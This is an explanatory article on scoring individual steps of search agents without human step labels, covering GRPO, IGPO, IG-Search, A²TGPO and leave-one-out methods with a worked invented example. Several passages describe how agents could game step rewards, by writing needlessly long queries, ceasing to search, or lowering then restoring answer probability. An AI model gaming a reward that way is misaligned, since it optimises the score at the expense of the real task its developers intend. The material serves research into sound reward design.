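# Scoring the steps of research and browsing agents without step labels

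## What a research agent does and why its steps have no labels

A research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching, reading the results, and deciding what to look for next until it has an answer. Developers train these agents on large collections of questions, each stored with a reference answer that they treat as correct (papers also say "gold answer" or "ground truth"). A program can therefore check the agent's answer instantly. There is no such reference for the individual searches. To judge whether a particular search was useful or a waste of time, a person would have to read through the whole process, and people have done this for almost none of the material.

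A step label is a human judgment of a single step. Without step labels, researchers who want to tell good steps from bad ones have to compute a number for each step from other information. That number is called a step score, or a process reward when it is used in training. The wider problem of dividing credit or blame for a result among the steps that led to it is called credit assignment.

### One run, from question to answer

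Most search agents follow the loop described in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The model writes some reasoning. If it lacks a fact, it writes a search query between two markers. A program sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The model then reasons again, using the question, its earlier reasoning and queries, and all the documents retrieved so far. When it has enough information, it writes an answer between another pair of markers and stops. One cycle of reasoning, query and results is a step (many papers say "turn"). The full sequence from question to answer is a run ("trajectory" or "rollout").

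Runs vary widely in length. Wu and colleagues allow at most four searches, each returning three passages from a stored copy of Wikipedia. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives a range of 10 to more than 100 steps for agent runs in general.

An invented example will help here and later on. The question is: in which city did the designer of the Stellen Bridge receive her first prize? The reference answer is Ghent. Whoever wrote the question had a particular chain of facts in mind, a reference route, which leads from the bridge to its designer, Mara Velten, then to her biography, then to the prize, then to Ghent. The agent goes another way:

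- Step 1 finds a page according to which the bridge's design won at the Arden Congress.
- Step 2 is a dead end.
- Step 3 finds the proceedings of the congress, which record that the bridge's designer received her first prize there, in Ghent.
- Step 4 finds a newspaper that confirms it.

The agent answers "Ghent". It's the right answer, and the agent has never come across the designer's name.

### One score for the whole run

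An outcome score evaluates a whole run using only its final answer. Wu and colleagues use a word-overlap measure called F1, which is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the agent's words that occur in the reference answer and the fraction of the reference answer's words that occur in the agent's. If the reference answer is "Ghent", then "Ghent" scores 1 and "Ghent, Belgium" scores 2/3, because only half of its words match. A run that breaks the required format scores 0, whatever the answer.

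Scoring the outcome takes little human effort, since nobody has to look at the run. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that humans still influence the score through the target attached to each task. If that target is wrong, the outcome score is wrong too, and a run that found the right answer gets no credit.

GRPO, a widely used training method for search agents, turns outcome scores into training pressure. The policy (the model in training) attempts the same question several times, and each run's score r becomes an "advantage" relative to the group:

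advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes the text of a run more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the agent attempts the Stellen question five times and gets it right once. The scores are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the successful run has an advantage of +2 and each of the others has −0.5.

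The method is crude in how it scores the steps within a run. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes an outcome version in which every token (a word or word fragment) that the model wrote in a run gets that run's number. The dead end in step 2 gets the same +2 as the discovery in step 3. If one of the failed runs also found the congress proceedings but then misread them, its good search gets the same −0.5 as the misreading.

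When all five runs get the same score, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training, even if one run went straight to the evidence and another found it only after several detours. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a major bottleneck and reports that it is far from rare.

GRPO can also use scores for individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version with a reward at the end of each step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards. But meaningful step scores are hard to get.

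### How often good steps take the blame

Wu and colleagues estimated how often training penalises good steps. They had no step labels, so for each question they pooled all the documents that correct runs had retrieved and called these "silver" documents. A run counted as correct if its F1 was at least 0.7 and no other run on that question scored higher. They counted a penalised step, meaning one with a negative advantage, as likely correct if every document it retrieved was in the pool. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 43.97% of the penalised intermediate steps passed this test. The share was higher in the early rounds, where later steps can most easily spoil a good start.

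The 44% may be inaccurate because the stand-in is based only on what a step retrieved, and correct runs retrieve useless documents too. In the Stellen example, the documents from the dead end count as silver along with the congress proceedings, so a failed run that reached the same dead end would get full credit for it. Wu and colleagues judged by hand 100 steps whose documents were all silver and found that 89% had helped. A language model given the same instructions put the figure at 83%. It also judged 17% of steps with no silver documents to be helpful, so the stand-in errs in both directions. Every step in a correct run has only silver documents by construction, so the 89% applies to penalised steps only to the extent that the sample came from failed runs.

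Human labels give a lower number. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs of tool-using agents. In the failed runs, the labellers marked 25.5% of steps as correct on HotpotQA (questions that combine several Wikipedia pages) and 27.1% on GAIA (harder questions that need the open web). Roughly another tenth were neutral. But once a step went wrong, the labellers also had to mark every later step that depended on it as wrong, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated. A sensible search built on an earlier error would therefore be marked wrong, though it may well pass the silver-document test.

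The agents and models differ as well, so there's no reason to expect the two figures to match. A fair reading seems to be between a quarter and a little under a half, and even the low end means that GRPO regularly trains a model against searches it should repeat. Training on outcomes also makes the opposite error, reinforcing the 14.0% of steps in the successful HotpotQA runs that were wrong.

### Step labels in mathematics

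One way to get step labels is to pay people for them, as researchers have done in mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems. A step was positive if it was "correct and reasonable", negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, and neutral if unclear. The labels covered each solution only up to its first wrong step. The researchers used them to train a process reward model, which scores each step.

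To test the process reward model, they sampled many solutions to each problem, used the model to pick one, and counted how often the pick had the right final answer. On recent exam questions in mathematics and science, with 100 solutions per problem, the model picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

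Labels on that scale are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoid them in *Math-Shepherd*. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they cut a solution off after that step and have a language model finish it several times. The soft estimate is the fraction of these continuations that reach the reference answer. The hard estimate is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. With eight continuations, the number they used to build their training data, three successes give a soft estimate of 0.375 and a hard estimate of 1.

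On 160 hand-labelled steps, the hard estimate was right 86% of the time with four continuations. More continuations made it less accurate, because the more often a model tries, the more likely it is that one attempt recovers from a bad step, which then counts as good. Training with the scores still raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for training with a reward model based on final answers.

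Labels like these are answer-keyed: without a reference answer nobody can compute them, and with a wrong one they come out wrong.

Both methods take much more work when the steps are searches, because each continuation also has to query the search engine again. Wang and colleagues already list the computation required as a limitation, and their continuations only needed a model to generate more text. A run with ten searches has nine left after the first, eight after the second and so on, for a total of 45. Eight continuations from every point would therefore add 360 searches to label one run, assuming each continuation lasts as long as the original run did. Liu and colleagues call the cost prohibitive. On the live web, the same query may also return different pages each time.

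People also find a search harder to judge than a line of algebra, because they need to know what there was to find as well as what is on the page. Fan and colleagues hired annotators with a computer science degree and at least a year's experience with language models, and tested and trained them first. Pilot studies still showed that the harder tasks left too much room for disagreement, so the annotators were given official solutions and labels proposed by three language models as guidance, with instructions to verify each step independently. The resulting benchmark, which Fan and colleagues describe as the first human-labelled one of its kind, has about a hundredth as many labels as the mathematics collection.

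### Three things a step score can mean

People may mean quite different things when they call a step "good", and Zhang warns against combining these meanings into one unspecified number called credit.

A step can be *sound*, meaning that it was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time and that the agent didn't misread the result. This is close to what Lightman and colleagues asked their labellers to judge. Step 2 of the Stellen run might well be sound, since a search can be reasonable even when it finds nothing.

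A step can also make *progress*, meaning that a correct answer is more likely after it than before it. Step 1 of the Stellen run doesn't contain the answer, but it makes progress because the name of the congress gives the agent something to search for. Step 2 makes no progress. *Math-Shepherd* estimates only the chance of success after a step. Measuring progress also requires subtracting the chance before the step, because otherwise a useless step after a very good one also scores high. An unsound step can still make progress, since a search based on a false memory can find the right page.

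Finally, a step can be *needed*: the result would have been worse without it. Here the comparison is with a run that never happened. Zhang writes it as a difference between two expected results from the same starting point,

Δ = E[result | this step] − E[result | another step in its place]

and the awkward part is "another step in its place". It could be no search at all, a random search, or whatever the agent would typically have done instead, and each choice gives a different Δ. It also matters how the run continues afterwards. Step 3 looks indispensable in the Stellen run, but the newspaper in step 4 carries the same fact, so the agent might have got to Ghent anyway.

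### Four ways to check a step score

Suppose somebody proposes a new way of scoring steps. How would anyone know that the scores mean something? Researchers use four kinds of check.

One is agreement with human labels. Two of Fan and colleagues' annotators independently gave a step the same label 89.1% of the time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.767, which allows for agreement by chance), so a score that matches the labels nine times in ten does about as well as a second person. But the labels mix soundness with progress, because a step had to be factually right *and* clearly advance the task to count as correct. A reasonable step that led nowhere was labelled neutral. The annotators could also see the official solution. When a separate group labelled 100 runs without the model-written suggestions, it agreed with the original labels on 84.06% of steps, so those suggestions probably didn't distort the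 labels much. That test doesn't show how much the official solution influenced the labels, which is the main concern for a run like the Stellen one that reaches the answer by a route the solution doesn't contain.

Another way to check step scores is to combine each run's scores into a single number and see whether runs with higher numbers tend to be correct. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, Wang and colleagues take the lowest, and Fan and colleagues count the positive steps or take their share. On GAIA, with eight runs per question, Fan and colleagues first had a judge model (a language model that assesses runs or steps) pick out a run that looked successful. With their best judge, this gave 56.6% correct answers. Using that judge's step scores to choose among the promising runs raised the figure to 64.2%. However, the reported percentages all fit a set of 53 questions, and if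 that was the size of the test, the gain is four questions.

Failed runs in the same collection were longer than successful ones, averaging 5.2 steps versus 2.7 on HotpotQA and 7.8 versus 4.0 on GAIA. A step score that only penalized length would therefore predict the outcome reasonably well without measuring the quality of any particular step.

Replay is the most direct test of whether a step was needed. It means restarting a recorded run from a chosen step after changing something, such as removing a search result, and watching what the agent does. Zhang shows that the average difference between the two branches is an unbiased estimate of Δ, provided that both start from the same restored state and continue under the same conditions. Feeding the old text back to the model doesn't guarantee this, because the text doesn't contain the state of the search engine and the web. He therefore recommends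 repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much the results vary when nothing has been deliberately changed.

Records alone can't replace the experiment. Zhang proves this with a small example, which goes roughly as follows. An agent uses search A whenever a hidden condition is on and search B whenever it's off, and it always succeeds. The records would be the same whether A always works and B works only when the condition is off, or B always works and A works only when the condition is on. A is the better search in the first case and the worse one in the second.

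The fourth check is to train an agent with the scores as process rewards and see whether it answers more questions correctly. This test is popular because most people ultimately want a better agent. But it is indirect, because changing the rewards can help for reasons unrelated to whether the scores identify good steps.

Wu and colleagues shrink the penalty on a step in proportion to its share of silver documents, and make two other changes meant to keep training stable. Their method raised the average F1 of Qwen2.5-7B over seven sets of questions from 49.15 under ordinary GRPO to 56.70. When they replaced the step-by-step adjustment with a rule that halved the penalty on every intermediate step, good or bad, the score was 55.1, so about four fifths of the improvement needed no information about which steps were good. Part of the gain presumably came from stability alone, because the ordinary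 GRPO run collapsed into gibberish after 58 of its 205 training steps, and its score comes from the last version saved before that.

Wu and colleagues also tried a more careful score, in which DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger language model, judged each step in place of the silver-document count. The average was practically the same, at 56.74, but training took 67% longer and used three times the hardware. They suspect that training works even with fairly noisy scores, as long as better steps tend to score higher than worse ones. If they're right, two scores can disagree about many individual steps and still produce equally good agents. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics. The soft estimates came closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew, but a reward model trained on them did no better than one trained on the hard estimates.

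## Scoring a step by how much it raises the probability of the reference answer

One way to measure progress is to stop the agent after each step, add the reference answer as if the agent had just written it, and compute the probability the model assigns to it. If the probability is higher than it was one step earlier, the step counts as progress. This takes less compute than finishing a run several times from every step, because the agent doesn't have to search or write anything extra.

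*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method called IGPO based on this idea, and several later methods are variations on it.

### The calculation

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score a step, a program takes the run up to that point and appends the reference answer, in the format the agent uses for its own answers and after a stock sentence to the effect that there is now enough information. One pass through the policy then gives the probability of each token in the answer, given everything before it. For an answer of L tokens, IGPO averages the logarithms:

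ℓₜ = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L

Dividing by L keeps long answers from looking improbable just because they have more tokens. Exponentiating the result gives Pₜ = exp(ℓₜ), the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For a one-token answer, this is the token's probability.

In the first version of the paper, the score of step t is the change in probability, Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁. In the ICLR 2026 conference version, it is the change in log probability, ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁. Both definitions go by the name IGPO in other papers. *A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) gives the difference in probabilities, while *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) gives the difference in log probabilities. In both versions of the IGPO paper, the final turn, where the agent writes its answer, gets the ordinary outcome score.

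If the policy in the Stellen run gives "Ghent" a probability of 0.02 before any search, and 0.03, 0.02, 0.80 and 0.90 after the four steps, the changes are +0.01, −0.01, +0.78 and +0.10. They add up to 0.88, which is the last probability minus the first, so any other route between the same two probabilities would have the same total. This method does not penalize the agent for never learning the designer's name, which is an advantage over scores tied to a reference route.

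The division of credit among the steps is less satisfactory. Step 1 gets almost none, even though it found the name of the congress, without which the agent probably wouldn't have looked for the proceedings. Its page is a bridge document, which doesn't help to answer the question by itself but leads to the search that does. Such a page barely raises the model's confidence in "Ghent" when the agent finds it.

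Using log probabilities helps somewhat. The changes become +0.41, −0.41, +3.69 and +0.12, so the lead in step 1 now counts for more than the confirmation in step 4. The rise from 0.02 to 0.03 in step 1 is proportionally large, though small in absolute terms.

Wang, Dai and colleagues report a real run with the same difficulty. The agent must find the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp. It first looks up Augusta Marie, then her parents, then her mother's date of birth, and answers correctly. The first search scores −0.39 and the next two +0.45 and +0.78. The first search returned a page about the right person, and looking her up is a sensible way to begin, but Wang, Dai and colleagues present it as a failed retrieval that deserved its penalty.

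### Passing credit back to earlier steps

IGPO doesn't train on these raw scores. It first standardises them within the group of runs on the same question, as GRPO does with outcome scores, and then gives each step its own standardised score plus those of all later steps in the run:

advantage of step t = Aₜ + γAₜ₊₁ + γ²Aₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ could make distant steps count for less, but Wang, Dai and colleagues set it to 1. Every step before a discovery therefore shares in the credit for it, including dead ends as well as a search that led to the discovery two steps later.

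Suppose the agent attempts the Stellen question five times, as before, and the four failed runs also take four steps each but never change the probability of "Ghent". Leaving aside the outcome score, which adds the same amount to every step of a run, the successful run's advantages come out as follows:

- With changes in probability, 4.13 for step 1, 4.33 for the dead end, 4.65 for step 3 and 0.33 for step 4.
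- With changes in the logarithm, 3.75, 3.48, 4.21 and −0.09.

In the first version, the dead end ranks above the step that found the lead. This happens because consecutive advantages differ by a single standardised score, and a gain of 0.01 is below the group's average of 0.044, so including it lowers the total. The log scale puts the two steps in the right order, though they are still close together. The newspaper that confirmed the answer now has a slightly negative value.

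### Results in training

Wang, Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with live Google search, allowing ten turns per run and sampling sixteen runs per question. The agent's F1 averaged 60.2 over seven sets of questions, compared with 51.9 for GRPO under the same settings. For the smaller 3B model, the averages were 48.9 and 32.3. They measured that the scoring added less than 0.02% to the time of a training step.

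Training with the step scores alone, without any outcome score, gave averages of 53.5 for the larger model and 34.6 for the smaller one, a little better than GRPO and far below training with both scores. For both models, step scores alone did worse than GRPO on all three sets of questions that need a single fact, and better on all four that need several. This is what one would expect if the scores carry information about intermediate steps, since a question that takes one search involves hardly any of them.

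The choice of scale mattered less. Using changes in probability, the larger model scored 58.7 when the researchers standardised step and outcome scores together, and 59.4 when they standardised them separately. Switching to changes in log probability raised the score to 60.2. Changes in raw probability were therefore enough to produce most of the improvement over GRPO.

Some of the gain from step scores probably has little to do with identifying good steps. GRPO learns nothing from a question when all runs receive the same score, and almost any score that varies between runs would restore some training signal. Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, makes this argument about a related method and suggests that what the score measures may be secondary as long as it varies enough. In Dou's experiment, ordinary GRPO collapsed until every output broke the required format. All runs then received the same penalty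 of −2, which left no training signal for the model to recover. Training with step scores avoided the collapse and ended at an F1 of 0.518, compared with 0.430 for the best GRPO checkpoint. But Dou sampled only two runs per question, which makes ties especially common, trained each method once, and didn't test a meaningless but varying score as a control.

Wang, Dai and colleagues also tested the content of the runs. They took questions that both the IGPO agent and the GRPO agent had answered correctly, removed the final answers, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer the answer from the remaining reasoning. It succeeded for 92.0% of the larger IGPO agent's runs and 89.0% of the GRPO agent's. The IGPO agent apparently writes down slightly more of what supports its answer, but this result describes the trained agent and is only indirect evidence about the scores.

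*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that uses the same quantity before training on a run begins. It chooses which unfinished runs to continue, so that more of the sampling budget goes to promising ones.

### Do higher totals go with correct answers?

Dou checked this on 3,972 runs in a simpler setting than web search, where the agent chooses which documents to read from a small fixed collection. A frozen copy of the model computes the log-probability of the reference answer, so that the same evidence keeps the same score while the policy changes. Correct runs had a mean total gain of 4.06, partly correct ones 3.28 and wrong ones 2.10. Runs that broke the format averaged 2.97, so many of them had apparently found useful evidence but failed to write a valid answer.

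Correct runs had a larger total gain than wrong ones, as they should, and length doesn't explain the difference. Correct runs averaged 1.5 turns and wrong ones 1.3, but the gain per turn was also higher in the correct runs, at roughly 2.7 compared with 1.6.

Dou warns that higher gains may reflect easier questions instead of better reading, which is a serious concern. A question answered in the first sentence of a document will tend to produce both larger gains and more correct answers than one whose answer has to be pieced together from two documents, however well the agent chooses. Comparing right and wrong runs on the same question would remove this problem. The runs come from several checkpoints tested on the same 1,000 questions, so easy questions recur in the data. Dou's formula also doesn't divide by the length of the answer, so an answer can produce a large total just because it is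 long.

The comparison also cannot test how the scores divide credit among the steps, because a total gain depends only on the first and last probabilities. The figures show only that models tend to end up more confident in the reference answer when they go on to give it, which is to be expected.

A better test compares the log-probability of the reference answer with a success rate estimated by sampling continuations, which takes more compute. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for grade-school mathematics in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 225 intermediate points in 84 solutions, had the model continue 32 times from each point, and recorded how often it reached the correct answer. This success rate had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the log-probability of the reference answer, but only 0.25 with the step's position in the solution.

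So the model's confidence in the reference answer gives some indication of its chance of reaching that answer, at least in short problems without searching. But part of the correlation must come from differences between problems, since an easy problem has high values on both measures at every step. A step score is also the difference between two such estimates, and differences are noisier than the estimates.

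### Comparing the pages with random ones

IGPO gives one score to a whole step, including the reasoning, the query and the pages that came back. Suppose the agent in the Stellen run had guessed "probably Ghent" in its reasoning before it found the proceedings. The probability of "Ghent" would jump because models readily repeat text in their context, and IGPO would give the lucky guess credit that belongs to the search.

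Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, try to isolate the contribution of the search. They keep the run up to the query as it is, replace the retrieved pages with pages from randomly chosen searches on other questions, and compare:

scoreₜ = ℓ(real pages) − average of ℓ(random pages)

Here ℓ is again the reference answer's average log-probability per token. After each search, their agent writes a short summary of the pages, and they swap the summary along with the pages. Because the reasoning and the query are the same on both sides of the comparison, the effect of a guess made before the search largely cancels out.

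One baseline for scoring a step keeps its query but replaces the results with irrelevant ones. If the pages were removed instead, the original and the baseline would also differ in length and layout, which can change the model's probabilities regardless of content. Liang and colleagues trained with each of several baselines, and the one with no pages did worst, mainly on questions that need several facts.

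They add the score only to the tokens of the search query, on top of the run's ordinary GRPO advantage, and they had to adjust it in several ways first:

- They set scores between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, because on questions the model can answer from memory, small values reflect what it already knew.
- They multiply negative scores by 0.1. At full strength, the penalties could teach the agent to stop searching altogether. Removing them completely also made results worse.
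- They compress scores above 3, so that a few extreme values don't dominate.
- They divide the score by the number of tokens in the query. Otherwise the agent can collect a larger total by writing needlessly long queries.

Two of these adjustments are meant to stop the agent from gaming the score. Wang, Dai and colleagues had argued that IGPO isn't vulnerable to this, because training on step scores alone didn't collapse. The experience with IG-Search suggests that whether an agent can game the score depends a good deal on how the score is used in training.

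With Qwen2.5-3B, Liang and colleagues report an average of 43.0% exactly correct answers over seven question sets. This is 1.6 points above the best method that scores whole runs and 0.9 points above GiGPO, which compares steps taken from matching states in different runs. Training took about 6.4% longer.

If random pages would have left the probability of "Ghent" unchanged in the Stellen run, step 1 scores 0.41, which is below the threshold of 0.5 and becomes zero. The comparison with random pages accounts for lucky guesses and long contexts, but the lead in step 1 gets no credit of its own.

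### Comparing steps at the same position

Chen and colleagues object instead that IGPO standardises the scores of all steps in all runs on a question together, although a first search and a fourth search start from very different situations. Once an agent has found the decisive page, later searches can do little to raise the probability of the reference answer, so even a good one will score poorly compared with the search that found the page.

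Their method, A²TGPO, compares each step only with steps at the same position in other runs on the same question:

Aₜ = (gainₜ − mean gain at position t) / standard deviation at position t

It then adds up the standardised scores from step t to the last search, as IGPO does, but divides the sum by the square root of the number of terms. Without this division, early steps would tend to have larger advantages because their sums include more terms. Finally, it adds the standardised outcome score. If only one run reaches a position, the step score is zero because there is no other run to compare it with.

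With the same five attempts as above, step 1 of the successful run now scores +2, because its gain of 0.01 stands out against four gains of zero. The dead end scores −2. After summing and dividing, the values are 2.00 for step 1, 1.15 for the dead end, 2.83 for step 3 and 2.00 for step 4. This is the most sensible division of credit so far.

However, standardising discards the size of the gain, so the first search would also have scored +2 if noise alone had raised the probability by 0.0001. With only a handful of runs per question, this could easily happen often.

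The method also assumes that runs at the same position are in similar situations. Chen and colleagues measured an average context similarity of 0.62 between runs at the same position, compared with 0.38 across positions. But same-position similarity falls from 0.86 at the first step to 0.42 at the fifth. By then, one run may already have found the answer and be doing a routine check while another is just finding it, and the later discovery will score higher than the check.

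Averaged over three models, A²TGPO beat earlier training methods by 1.75 points on questions that need several facts and by 1.69 points on questions that need one. These gains are for the full method, which combines the comparison by position and the rescaled sum with a rule that lets high-scoring steps change the policy more in a single update.

### Counting only record highs

If the probability of the reference answer falls from 0.80 to 0.30 and then returns to 0.80, the step that restores it scores +0.50 even though the run has made no net gain. A scheme that ignores negative scores would give the whole sequence a positive total, and an agent could learn to lower the probability in order to raise it again.

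Wang, Wang and colleagues prevent this by giving credit only when the log-probability exceeds its highest previous value:

scoreₜ = max(0, ℓₜ − highest earlier ℓ)

The scores then add up to the highest value reached minus the starting value, so a detour that never exceeds the previous highest value doesn't change the total. In the Stellen run, step 3 scores slightly less than before, because the first part of its rise only makes up for the drop at step 2.

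The rule doesn't penalize steps that lower the probability of the reference answer. If an agent finds the proceedings but misreads them and settles on "Antwerp", the probability of "Ghent" falls sharply, yet the run keeps all the credit it had earned. Scoring each step by the plain change in probability would give the misreading a negative score. This is one reason the outcome score is still needed, and Wang, Wang and colleagues combine it with the step scores.

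The evidence on how much the record-high rule itself contributes is thin, and it comes from written and visual reasoning problems without searches. In the sample of 84 solutions, the rank correlation with the estimated chance of success was 0.671 for the record-high total and 0.670 for the plain total. A 3B model trained on text problems averaged 63.0% correct answers with the record-high score and no outcome score, compared with 60.5% using only the log-probability after the complete reasoning. It averaged 63.9% when trained on outcomes alone and 65.1% with the full method. Each of these training results comes from a single run.

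Wang, Wang and colleagues' default method doesn't use the scores to tell steps apart. It adds them up and applies the total, relative to the other runs on the question, to all of the reasoning. Since all runs on a question start from the same probability, the starting value cancels and the method ranks runs by the highest confidence each one reached. When they divided the same total among individual steps instead, the average was 64.4%, compared with 64.9% for the matching version that didn't divide it. They don't consider a gap of that size reliable.

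The table gives the Stellen run's scores before they are summed over later steps. The scores in the random-pages column reflect the threshold and the compression of large values, and those in the same-position column assume four failed runs without any gain.

| Step | Probability of "Ghent" afterwards | Change in probability | Change in logarithm | Against random pages | Same position | Record highs |
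|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: finds the congress | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.41 | 0 | +2 | +0.41 |
| 2: dead end | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.41 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3: finds the proceedings | 0.80 | +0.78 | +3.69 | +3.52 | +2 | +3.28 |
| 4: finds the newspaper | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.12 | 0 | +2 | +0.12 |

All the methods score the newspaper after the proceedings, so the earlier page gets most of the credit for a fact that both contain. Removing one step from the finished run would treat the two pages more equally.

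### When the reference answer is the problem

These scores all depend on the exact text of the reference answer, so they can be misleading even when that answer is correct.

**The policy may already give the answer a high probability before it searches.** If "Ghent" starts at 0.90, all the searches together can gain at most 0.11 on the log scale, compared with 3.91 from a start of 0.02. A careful search that confirms the answer gets no credit, and Liang and colleagues found that relevant pages can even produce small negative scores by introducing competing facts. The possible gain is also limited when the question names the candidates. In one of the printed IGPO runs, the question is which of two films has the younger director, so a guess starts at around one half and the possible gain is about 0.69.

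**The answer may have several names.** Suppose the policy can write "Ghent" or "Gent", and step 3 raises "Ghent" from 0.02 to 0.80 while "Gent" stays at 0.01. If the stored answer happens to be "Gent", the discovery scores zero. A list of accepted names helps, but it matters how the method combines them:

- Liang and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the names, which gives a gain of 1.84. The agent loses half its credit for settling on one spelling.
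- Wang, Wang and colleagues use the most probable name at each point, which gives 3.69.
- Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, define the gain for a whole set of valid answers, by adding up their probabilities before taking the logarithm. This gives 3.30.

Adding up the probabilities seems the most principled of the three. The score then becomes a semantic information gain, which measures how much more likely the model has become to give the right answer in any accepted wording. But summing doesn't combine well with averaging over tokens, because geometric means of token probabilities don't add up like probabilities.

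Someone also has to supply the list of equivalent answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues had a larger language model write up to five equivalent forms of the answer to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 61.4%, again in single runs.

**The answer may be long.** The first token of a name often makes the remaining tokens nearly certain. If a search raises the first token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, a one-token answer gains 2.20. A five-token answer whose other tokens were already nearly certain gains a fifth of that, 0.44, which IG-Search would set to zero. Dou likewise expects scores to be noisy for long or ambiguous answers.

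**The question may have another correct answer.** Wang, Dai and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA, "Who is the author of Childhood?", for which the reference answer is Leo Tolstoy. Nathalie Sarraute also wrote a book called *Childhood*, and when the agent found it and settled on her, the step scored −0.81. The researchers report that such questions were common in the training data and name them as the main reason IGPO sometimes does worse than GRPO.

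A list of names can't easily fix this, because Tolstoy and Sarraute are different answers to an incomplete question, and whoever compiles the list would have to notice the ambiguity first.

**The reference answer may be wrong.** If the stored answer to the Stellen question is mistakenly "Bruges" and all five runs correctly answer "Ghent", they all tie at zero under ordinary GRPO, and the mistake does no harm. With step scores, finding the proceedings might lower the probability of "Bruges" from 0.03 to 0.005, a change of −1.79 on the log scale. The runs' scores then differ depending on how early they find the proceedings and how clearly they read them, and training pushes the agent away from the best evidence.

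Wang, Dai and colleagues list as a strength of IGPO that it provides a signal even when no run produces the reference answer. They also acknowledge that it amplifies errors in the data. Both effects follow from scoring steps against the reference answer. IG-Search would reduce the harm, since it shrinks negative scores to a tenth of their size, but it would still give full credit for a page that made "Bruges" more likely.

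IGPO had a lower F1 than GRPO on about 3.6% of the test questions. This figure doesn't really measure how much harm faulty reference answers do in practice, although Wang, Dai and colleagues take it as a sign of robustness. It counts test questions on which the finished agent did worse for any reason, and doesn't show how many training questions had faulty answers or how well the agent would have done without them. A direct test would replace a known share of the reference answers with wrong ones and measure how quickly each method deteriorates.

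### Why confidence alone can't replace the reference answer

A step can also be scored without the reference answer, which avoids the many problems that answer can cause, by rewarding the step for making the model more certain of any answer, right or wrong. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many answers and zero when one answer has all of it. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that a fall in entropy doesn't by itself imply any progress towards a correct answer.

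A case with two possible answers is enough to see why. The model starts at 0.5 for each. A step then moves it to 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other, and it is equally likely to favour the true answer or the false one. The model becomes more certain every time, with entropy falling from 0.69 to 0.33. But the average change in the log-probability of the true answer is

½ log(0.9 / 0.5) + ½ log(0.1 / 0.5) = ½ log 0.36 ≈ −0.51

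A score based on certainty would reward every one of these steps, even though on average they don't raise the probability of the true answer and they lower its log probability. The agent could find misleading pages as often as good ones and get the same reward for both.

Certainty is useful only if the steps that increase it favour the true answer on average. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call this the stepwise informativeness assumption and treat it as something to test for each model. They tested sixteen open models on four sets of reasoning problems. In models trained only to predict text, falling entropy wasn't a reliable sign that the correct answer was becoming more probable. The connection generally became stronger after further training on worked solutions or with rewards. But it could weaken again when the problems were too hard for the model, and a search agent in training spends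 much of its time on such problems.

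## Removing one step from a finished run

IGPO scores each step using only the text that existed at that point, so a page whose value becomes clear later may get no credit. *LOTAPO* (Zhu, Wu and Wang, 2026) scores the steps after the run has finished. It removes one search step, leaves all the others in place, and measures how much less probable the reference answer becomes. This general method is called leave-one-out scoring.

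### The calculation

Let ℓ again be the average log-probability per token that the policy gives the reference answer after reading some text. The score of step t is

scoreₜ = ℓ(full run) − ℓ(run without step t)

The "full run" stops at the last search result. Zhu and colleagues leave out the agent's closing reasoning and answer, which would reveal the answer regardless of what the searches found. To remove a step, a program replaces the step's reasoning, query and results with a fixed placeholder. The score is positive if removing the step makes the reference answer less probable, and negative if it makes the answer more probable.

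They give an example in which the two methods disagree. The question is who the main character in *Green Eggs and Ham* is, and one search returns a passage about Sam-I-Am, the right answer. The reference answer becomes less probable right after this search, so comparing its log-probability before and after gives the step a score of −1.858. Later in the run, the agent works out which of the book's two characters drives the plot. When the search is removed but that later reasoning is kept, the log-probability of the reference answer falls by 1.556, so this method scores the same step +1.556.

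In the Stellen run, the full text gives "Ghent" a probability of 0.90. Suppose removing single steps gives the values below. The last column shows the scores after the scaling described next, assuming the same four failed runs as before, in which removing a step changes nothing.

| Step removed | Probability of "Ghent" without it | Fall in probability | Score (fall in logarithm) | After scaling |
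|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: finds the congress | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 2.13 |
| 2: dead end | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: finds the proceedings | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 2.13 |
| 4: finds the newspaper | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.118 | 2.82 |

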